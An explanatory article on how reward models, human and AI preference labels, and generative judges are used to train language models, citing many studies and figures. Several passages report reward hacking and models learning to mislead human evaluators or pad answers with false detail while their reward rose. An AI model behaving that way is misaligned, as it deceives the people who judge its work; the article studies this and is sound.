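# Generative and deliberative reward models as a source of feedback for AI alignment

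## How human feedback trains a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, mostly web pages. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it a usable assistant, so developers train it further on judgments of its replies, either comparing two or rating one. People once supplied nearly all of these judgments. AI systems now supply many of them, often as reward models, which score or rank answers so that developers can train another model on the results. Older reward models output only a number. A generative reward model judges by producing text or through the probabilities it assigns to possible words. A deliberative reward model is a generative one trained to reason at length before judging. All these reward models descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for learning from people.

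An example in Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows why training beyond text prediction matters. Two models are given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained only to predict text, names George W. Bush but then continues into gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

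### From comparisons to a score

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine at a time. Ranking produces many comparisons at once, since nine ranked answers give 36 pairs.

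Asking people to compare answers has two advantages over paying them to write more good ones. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Comparisons also work for qualities such as tone and harmlessness, which have no single correct response to imitate. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one of the poems even though the request has no correct answer.

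The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model. OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that converts its internal state into words, and had it output one number instead. The number has no natural unit. It gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that links the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the probability that a rater prefers A:

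P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

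Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives the raters' choices as high a probability as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences about 70% of the time, against 72% for the groups they were trained on. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. A better model would be hard to detect with these labels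 because the contractors disagreed so often.

### Training the policy

The model under training is called the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The score alone would be a dangerous target, so the training objective also charges the policy for drifting from the model it started as. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy receives

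r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. That change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer at least that much higher. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the term is usually called the KL penalty.

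The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. It learned from answers of a certain kind, and Liu and colleagues explain that a policy whose answers differ greatly from those may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving, a failure known as reward hacking.

The results made the method famous. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

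Later work has varied the recipe. Direct preference optimization, for instance, adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves and skips the separate reward model.

### Choosing among several answers

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first, and the policy does not change. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions of this procedure draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Drawing more answers raises the quality of the best one, but that helps only if the reward model can identify it.

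Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, builds the same comparison into training. PPO needs an additional large network to estimate the expected score, which it compares with the score an answer actually receives. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For the four answers above, the average is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the adjusted scores are +1.43, −0.65, +0.39 and −1.17. The update makes the first and third answers more probable and the other two less probable. The third answer may be mediocre, but it becomes more probable because it scored above the group's average.

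This arithmetic affects what a reward model has to get right. If the model scores every answer to a prompt a full point too high, subtracting the average removes the error. The policy learns nothing, however, when all four answers get the same score. The division also magnifies small differences, so two answers scored 0.50 and 0.51 change the policy as much as two scored 0.2 and 0.7, even if the 0.01 difference is noise. Some variants of GRPO omit the division, but Lambert notes that this has the drawback of giving less weight to hard prompts on which only a few of the attempts succeed.

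### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks do not need a reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, and a program can run tests on code the policy writes. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced much of the progress in models that reason at length, and DeepSeek's R1 model made it popular.

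Verifiable rewards only work for tasks whose results can be checked. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but no such test exists for whether the poem is good. Even in mathematics, checking only the final answer gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists verifiable rewards as task-specific and limited in generality.

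The prompts that customers sent to OpenAI in the InstructGPT period give a rough idea of how many requests programs can't grade. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle most easily. Those figures predate coding agents, and programs can probably grade a larger share of requests today, but a person or a model still has to judge the responses to many of them.

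### Why human labels run short

Cost is the most obvious constraint on human feedback. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor work out the instructions. They also need to book raters for mathematics and code weeks ahead.

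Delays in collecting preference labels do more harm than delays with other kinds of data, because the labels are most useful when they cover answers from the current model or a close relative, and the model keeps changing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such changes among the common sources of error. Raters' labels can drift over time, and a trained policy can write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Fixing the second problem requires new labels, which means another round with the vendor.

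Raters also disagree, and more money does not fix that. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes that two public datasets had merged into their published labels. Raters were split over which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then sorted a sample of the splits by cause. Length played a part in about four in ten, and errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. The three agreed only moderately on how to sort the splits, but most clearly came from taste or from prompts that allowed more than one reading.

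Standard reward models cannot express disagreement among raters. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on the two datasets, the models favoured one answer about as strongly where raters had split as where they had agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote. The researchers got better results from a reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead of a single score. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats merging votes as a consequential decision because it determines which readings of a prompt the trained model learns from.

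All this assumes that each rater has a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once on a 100-point scale. One rater scored an identical exchange, "Hello" answered by a short greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PRISM, one of their two datasets, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs. The share was only 20% when pooled over all raters, so the median figure is not the dataset's error rate.

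Ghafouri and colleagues found a more troubling pattern in the second dataset, PluriHarms, where the less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Averaging the ratings does not cancel out errors that lean one way. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers concede that they do not know whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be any better.

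Finally, raters cannot assess some answers, such as a long program with a subtle bug or an argument in a field they do not know. Their labels then measure how convincing the answer is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. In the same study, models trained on a reward that tracked true correctness gave more accurate answers, yet human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure when a right answer came with a weak explanation.

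### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

A scalar reward model, like InstructGPT's, outputs a number without giving reasons. A generative reward model uses the language model's ordinary output to make the judgment. It may write a rationale followed by a verdict, or developers may compare the probabilities it assigns to the words "A" and "B". A prompted AI judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no special training, only instructions on how to assess the answers. One widely used prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers briefly, to avoid favouring the longer one or the one that comes first, and to give its verdict in a fixed code. The boundary between generative reward models and prompted judges is loose, and Lambert treats them under one heading. "AI judge" serves as the general term for any language model that assesses answers, with or without special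 training.

Judging can be pairwise, a choice between two answers, or pointwise, a score for one answer. A scalar reward model combines the two, since it learns from pairs and then scores answers one at a time. Pointwise judging takes fewer judgments when there are many candidates. Sixteen answers need sixteen scores, whereas comparing each with every other takes 120 verdicts. But pointwise judging depends on applying the same scale to every answer, which the rater who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 did not do. Pairwise judging needs no such scale, because the judge only decides which of two answers is better.

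## Labels from an AI in place of human labels

A language model can supply judgments in place of human raters, who are slow, inconsistent and expensive. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure as RLHF but gets its preference labels or scores from an AI. The name comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, which used written principles to guide the labels. Lambert describes RLAIF as a default method in research on this stage of training.

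*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in AI labels as a difference between two probabilities. For a prompt and two answers, g is the probability that a human rater prefers the first answer, and g̃ is the probability that an AI judge does. RLHF trains on labels drawn from g, and RLAIF trains on labels drawn from g̃. By this definition, even a judge that always sides with the majority is biased when raters disagree. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the first answer and the judge picks it every time, g is 0.6 and g̃ is 1.

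### Labels, scores and direct preference training

The standard form of RLAIF replaces human labels with AI labels and trains an ordinary scalar reward model on them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a general-purpose model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked which answer was better and why. They then added the model's rationale to the prompt and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word. The order of the answers can affect the model's choice, so they repeated the process with the answers swapped and averaged the results. Each label is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, which the reward model learns to reproduce.

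The AI judge can also score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. In the version that Lee and colleagues introduced, direct-RLAIF, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge assigns to it:

s(y|x) = Σ i × P(i|y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge puts a probability of 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the weighted average is 7.1, which a last step rescales to between −1 and 1. Unlike a reward model, the general-purpose judge does not become less accurate as the policy's answers change, because it was not trained on the earlier ones. But the judge has to run on every answer the policy writes in training, so a large judge takes a lot of compute.

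Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses AI labels with neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm. It treats β × ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the same quantity as the KL penalty, as the score of an answer. It then puts the scores of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the loss

−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

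where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where the two stood in the starting model. Researchers often call this RLAIF too.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them directly can produce different preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same pair in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. A developer who switches from comparison labels to direct scores may therefore change what the policy learns, even with the same judge.

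### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

The argument for replacing human labels rests on three premises: an AI judge predicts human preferences well, its errors do not accumulate when a policy trains on them, and its labels are cheaper. If all three hold, a developer gets an equally good policy for less money.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested that conclusion by training policies on human labels and on AI labels for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The two reward models for each task learned from the same pairs of answers, and only the source of the labels differed. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 provided the AI labels, and a much smaller version served as the policy. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with a baseline trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

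| Outcome, as judged by people | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The policy trained on AI labels had a significant advantage on harmlessness.

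Part of the improvement over the baseline came from writing longer summaries. The trained policies' summaries averaged just over 160 characters, against 132 for the baseline. A statistical correction for length reduced their win rates to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels, so the two kinds of label still performed about equally. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

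The comparison is careful but narrow, because the policies were small and a rater can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute. AI judgment also affected the human-label policies, because the researchers used a language model, along with their own inspection, to choose which version of each policy the evaluators would see.

### How closely AI labels match human ones

With the best prompt for each task, the large PaLM 2 model's labels matched those of human raters on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among the people who labelled the summaries. This comparison favours the model because the researchers had kept only summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, while the human figure covers the whole dataset.

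The judge's size mattered more than the prompt. Agreement with human labels on summaries fell from 78% to 74% with a smaller PaLM 2 model and to 63% with the smallest. Asking for a rationale first raised agreement by about a point. Sampling 16 rationales and averaging the verdicts lowered it by two to five points, depending on how random the sampling was.

Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of prompt. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label answers to Chinese and English prompts. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs of answers from each main category. The middle column below gives the share of correct labels when GPT-3.5 Turbo simply compared the two answers.

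| Type of prompt | Judge alone | Judge plus answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Open question answering | 78% | 78% (no check applied) |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Other, including reasoning and summaries | 57% | 57% (no check applied) |

On multiple-choice questions, the judge did no better than a coin toss. Li and colleagues found that it tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. It could not always solve the problem, and it often failed to follow all the steps of solving, checking and then scoring. Current models solve school mathematics easily, so these figures are out of date. The same weakness may well return on harder questions, since a judge that can't solve a problem has little besides presentation on which to base its score.

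The right-hand column shows the effect of giving the judge a reference answer. The judge first checked whether each response reached the correct result, and every correct response beat every wrong one. It then compared reasoning only among the correct responses, leaving the wrong ones tied. The labels improved greatly. However, the reference answers came from existing datasets or human annotators, so the method reduced the human work for these prompts but did not eliminate it.

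### What label errors do to the policy

An imperfect judge can still train a good policy if its errors are random, because they largely cancel out over the thousands of pairs a reward model learns from. Some of the Google results are consistent with this. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% versus 79% on summaries, 68% versus 76% on helpfulness), yet the resulting policies were equally popular. Even the smallest judge, which agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, produced a policy whose summaries beat the baseline's in 68% of comparisons.

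The Tencent study shows what happens when the errors are mostly in one direction. Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the unchecked GPT-3.5 labels, then asked evaluators which of two answers they preferred and whether each answer was satisfactory on its own. Midway through training, the model won 58% of comparisons with its starting version, but the share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.9% to 58.3%. By the late stage of training, it was 54.6%. The test had only 240 prompts, so the first drop amounts to 11 answers and the whole decline to 20. However, the average score on four standard benchmarks also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

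The two results are compatible because the policy had learned to improve the style of answers that were already good enough. It also added detail, some of it false. In one example, evaluators asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gave only that line, while the trained model quoted much of the poem and added a commentary that misdescribed it.

Checking the labels helped. The policy trained on the checked labels won 57% of comparisons with the starting model, and its share of satisfactory answers rose to 65%, a gain of five answers. Its benchmark scores still fell when training went on long enough. Better labels in a category did not reliably improve the policy in that category. For example, scores on a school mathematics benchmark rose somewhat with the unchecked labels but not with the checked ones.

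This makes the Google study less reassuring. For summaries and helpful replies, its evaluators only ranked answers against each other. A policy that became more appealing but less accurate, as the Tencent model did, could have done well on that test. The second premise is therefore plausible when the judge can recognize what makes an answer good, but it failed on a mix of tasks where the judge often could not. Both studies fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not reduce its bias.

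### Labels compared with imitation

Even if AI labels on a policy's answers improve the policy, the same AI might help more by writing answers for the policy to imitate. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two uses. Developers of open models at the time often fine-tuned a policy on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it further on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step raised scores, but the gain could have come from the labels or simply from switching to a better model.

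To separate these explanations, the researchers used the same prompts for every method. One group of policies was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%. For most base models, the labels raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points. Another group was trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers on all the prompts, and it matched or beat the first group for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

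Sharma and colleagues used no human evaluators. The model that supplied the labels also judged the final test, with the same prompt. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, so it is more surprising that they did not do better. But without human evaluators, the test cannot show which policies people would have preferred.

A simulation with 100 possible answers suggests a reason. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Labels on pairs of the student's own answers improved the student, but it still did worse than a student that copied the teacher, because labels can only reinforce answers that a model has sampled. The base model mattered too. Mistral 7B did nearly as well learning from comparisons of Llama 7B's answers as from comparisons of its own, but Llama 7B did poorly with either set.

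The same objection could apply to the Google study, whose baseline for summaries was trained to imitate Reddit users and whose main judge was far larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues did not report a policy trained to imitate the judge's summaries. But they also ran direct-RLAIF on helpful replies with one model as both the judge and the starting policy, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved, so a weak teacher cannot explain that gain. The objection also matters less for a developer whose own model is already among the strongest, since that developer has no better model to imitate.

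Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People judge answers more easily than they write them, so human comparisons may contain information that human-written examples lack. Judging is not easier for a language model, and comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one because the model has to read both.

### What a label costs

The third premise has the strongest support. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covered two passes through GPT-4, one for each order of the answers, with about 830 tokens (words or word fragments) of input and a 61-token rationale each time. In the Tencent study, paying three people to label a single pair cost ¥6.3, about 20 times the cost of having the AI label all nine answers to a prompt. In Lambert's 2026 figures, the ratio of human to AI cost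 is above 100.

These estimates omit some costs. The Google figure for human labels excludes the cost of training annotators, which would widen the price gap if included. Long reasoning would narrow the gap, since a 2,000-token rationale at 2023 prices would have raised the cost of an AI label to about $0.29. The price per label also doesn't measure its quality. GPT-3.5's labels on multiple-choice questions had almost no value, while a person with an answer key could have settled many of those pairs in seconds.

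### Sending some comparisons to people

If AI labels are good on some prompts and poor on others, developers can reserve human labeling for the prompts where AI labels are poor. Pooling AI and human labels does not target human effort in this way. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to the human ones for summaries, they got a win rate of 71% over the baseline, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

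Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router in *Hybrid Preferences* that assigns each comparison to either people or an AI for labeling. They started with 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref that had both human and AI labels. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given mix of these labels, and chose the mix with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on that mix did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. The prompts that benefited from human labels included those with a moderate safety concern or a moderately complex request.

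*RLTHF* (2025) has a general-purpose model label everything first. A reward model trained on those labels then helps identify the ones most likely to be wrong, people correct them, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports labels as good as a fully human set with less than half the human effort. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) instead uses human labels at the start, to train a small model that labels the rest of the data.

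Xia and colleagues keep all the AI labels and correct for the AI judge's bias. People label a small sample that the judge has also labelled. On this sample, the training loss under the judge's labels minus the loss under the human labels estimates the effect of the bias, and the method subtracts that estimate from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. To illustrate with a simple percentage, suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, both in the whole set and in the shared sample, while people pick it in 55% of the sample. The estimated bias is 15 percentage points, so the corrected figure for the whole set is 55%. In the paper's error bound, halving the judge's rate of disagreement with people roughly halves the number of human labels needed for the same precision.

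The method's experiments are less convincing than its theory. To imitate AI labels, the researchers took a set of labels they treated as correct, flipped 40% of them at random and then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In a test on writing positive film reviews, a policy trained on this mixture without the correction beat its starting model 84% of the time, one trained with the correction 93%, and one trained on all the correct labels 96%. But a real judge's errors often favour a particular kind of answer, which random flips don't reproduce. The "human" labels in this test also came from an AI, GPT-4o mini.

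*Labels or Preferences?* (2026), another theoretical paper, gives a reason to keep some labels of known quality. It studies how to divide a fixed budget between exact labels and human preferences over AI outputs. If the share of exact labels is negligible, the estimate becomes inconsistent, meaning it may not approach the right value no matter how much preference data the budget buys.

Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. NVIDIA, for example, has trained models on both human preferences from the data vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models. Although academic papers often report strong results without human data, many companies regard theirs as a major competitive advantage. One possible reason is that human data gives finer control over how a finished product behaves, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this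 or measured the best balance of human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks.

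## Reward models that write their judgment

The AI judges in the Google and Tencent studies were general-purpose models working from instructions. A developer who already has preference labels can train the judge on them instead. A generative reward model keeps the final layer that OpenAI removed from InstructGPT's reward model, so it can give its verdict as a word. Training a policy requires a numerical reward, so the developer has to convert the word into a number.

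### The probability of a word

The simplest generative reward model reads a prompt, two answers and an instruction to reply "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If z_A and z_B are the scores of the two letters and the model ignores all other words, then

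P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores of two letters in place of the scores of two answers. Training uses the same loss, applied to the correct letter. The main difference is that the model reads both answers together, whereas a scalar model scores each one separately.

As in the Google study, developers usually run the judge with the answers in both orders. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 0.70 chance of being better when it comes first and a 0.55 chance when it comes second. The answer's reward is the average, 0.625. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert such a probability to the scale of an ordinary reward model by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. Here, the answer scores ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, higher than the other answer.

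### A rationale before the verdict

When a task has right and wrong answers, a reward model can judge one answer without comparing it to another. In *Generative Verifiers*, an early study from Google DeepMind, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave a model a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, then asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This method did about as well as a scalar model or slightly better. Having the model write out a check of the solution before answering led to larger gains.

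In one of their examples, a customer cancels a $60 cable package, pays $10 for Netflix, and buys Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The proposed solution used $10 as the price of the pair, which gave a discounted total of $8 instead of $16. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative model calculated the $16 in its rationale and scored the solution 0.0015. A scalar model has to detect such an error in a single pass through the network, while a generative model can compute intermediate results in its rationale and use them in its verdict.

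Another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the training rationales. Zhang and colleagues kept only rationales that ended in the correct verdict, but this filter is weak because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They therefore gave Gemini a correct solution to compare against, which made errors easier to find. The reward model never received that solution.

When the trained generative model chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On competition problems, which were harder than any in the generative model's training data, it rose from 28% to 44.6%. But the lower figures are for a single attempt, so the gains include the benefit of having many solutions to choose from. On some related tests, a scalar model choosing from the same solutions did nearly as well as the generative model, reaching 53% against 56.1% on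 college mathematics and 90.6% against 91.1% on elementary mathematics.

The generative model also needed only about five solutions per competition problem, 6.4 times fewer, to match the scalar model's best-of-32 result. However, it scored each solution by averaging over 32 rationales, so judging five solutions took about 160 rationales, while the scalar model produced one number for each of its 32 solutions.

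### Training on the model's own rationales

Most preference datasets record which answer won but not why. Mahan and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, write its own training rationales. Their plain model, GenRM, learned only to predict the letter of the winning answer. For the version with reasoning, CoT-GenRM (short for "chain of thought"), they adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method. The model writes rationales for many pairs, the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the label, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

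The researchers tried two ways of training on the rationales. STaR-SFT trains the model to imitate those that led to the right verdict and discards the rest. STaR-DPO pairs a rationale that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, then uses direct preference optimization to make the first more probable and the second less so.

All the trained models in the table below learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The first column of results is for pairs held out from that dataset. The second is for RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

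| Judge | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, letter only | 52% | 61% |
| Untrained, with rationale | 68% | 75–78% |
| Scalar reward model | 73–74% | below 79% |
| GenRM | 73–74% | 79% |
| STaR-SFT | 67% | 77% |
| STaR-DPO | 74% | 82% |

On familiar pairs, the best generative models did only as well as the scalar model. Reasoning helped an untrained judge greatly, but it made no difference on familiar pairs once the models had trained on labels. UltraFeedback's labels also came from an AI, so the first column measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

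STaR-DPO's three-point lead over GenRM on unfamiliar pairs may depend on voting. The scores for judges with rationales are majority verdicts over 32 samples, and Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a single rationale might have given no advantage over GenRM's answer of a letter alone. The reasoning models were much stronger on safety, however, where STaR-DPO reached 91% and the best model without reasoning reached 82%.

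A second experiment gives better evidence that reasoning helps. The researchers trained the same kinds of model on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out problems from that dataset, the models without reasoning were right about 94% of the time and STaR-DPO 90%. But on RewardBench's reasoning problems, STaR-DPO scored 87%, GenRM 71% and the scalar model less than 50%, which is worse than guessing. An untrained judge that wrote a rationale scored 77%, so training without rationales had made the models worse at judging unfamiliar problems.

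Training judges to imitate successful rationales, a method called STaR, barely helped, perhaps because many of the rationales had reached the right answer by luck. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similarly small gain with a newer model, whose accuracy on pairs of stories rose from 60.0% to 60.7% with STaR. Reinforcement learning raised that accuracy to 83.2%. Reinforcement learning has since become the usual way to train judges that reason.

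The source of the rationales matters too. Mahan and colleagues also gave a model the correct verdict and asked it to write a justification. A judge trained on these justifications matched STaR-DPO on familiar pairs but did worse than the untrained judge on unfamiliar ones. Training entirely on GPT-4's rationales gave poor results on both kinds of pairs. The researchers suggest that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would have written. That can't be the whole explanation, since the judges in *Generative Verifiers* learned from another model's rationales and did well on harder problems.

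### Pretraining on answers without labels

Reward models usually learn only from labelled comparisons, whereas language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) added a stage of training without labels. The model first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which teaches it what answers look like and how they vary. It then trains on labelled pairs to predict which answer is preferred, "A" or "B", without writing a rationale.

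The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing factor ε, the model aims for a probability of 1 − ε on the labelled letter instead of 1. If d is the score of the correct letter minus the score of the other one, the loss for a pair becomes

−ln σ(d) + ε × d

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and the second penalizes confidence. Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training always favors more extreme scores. The main experiments use ε = 0.1, which makes the loss lowest when the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, or a d of about 2.2.

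Wang and colleagues trained several 8-billion-parameter models on the same 400,000 comparisons. Their scalar model averaged 74.1% on RewardBench, their ordinary generative model 80.0% and GRAM 85.1%. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, however, the scalar model (69.3%) beat the ordinary generative one (66.8%), and a scalar model with extra regularization beat GRAM by 72.7% to 70.4%. The researchers think a scalar model overfits more easily because it learns to map an answer directly to a number. As in the results of Mahan and colleagues, the advantage of generative models was mostly on unfamiliar data.

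Pretraining also reduces the number of labels needed for a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM judged summaries correctly 75.6% of the time, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000 pairs. In a separate test with 5,000 labels, accuracy was 56.5% without pretraining, 67.4% after pretraining on data without summaries, and 71.6% after pretraining on data with some summaries. However, the unlabelled answers in the main experiments came from a preference dataset with its labels hidden, so the study did not test pretraining on answers collected outside such datasets.

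### A critique followed by a number

A reward model can also write a critique of a single answer and then output an ordinary scalar score. Yu, Chen and colleagues built such a hybrid, Critic-RM, at Meta and described it in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025). They first had Llama 3.1 70B write ten critiques of each answer in a preference dataset, each with a grade from 1 to 10. They discarded any pair in which the losing answer's average grade was at least as high as the winner's. The model then either merged the remaining critiques into summaries or ranked them and kept the best two.

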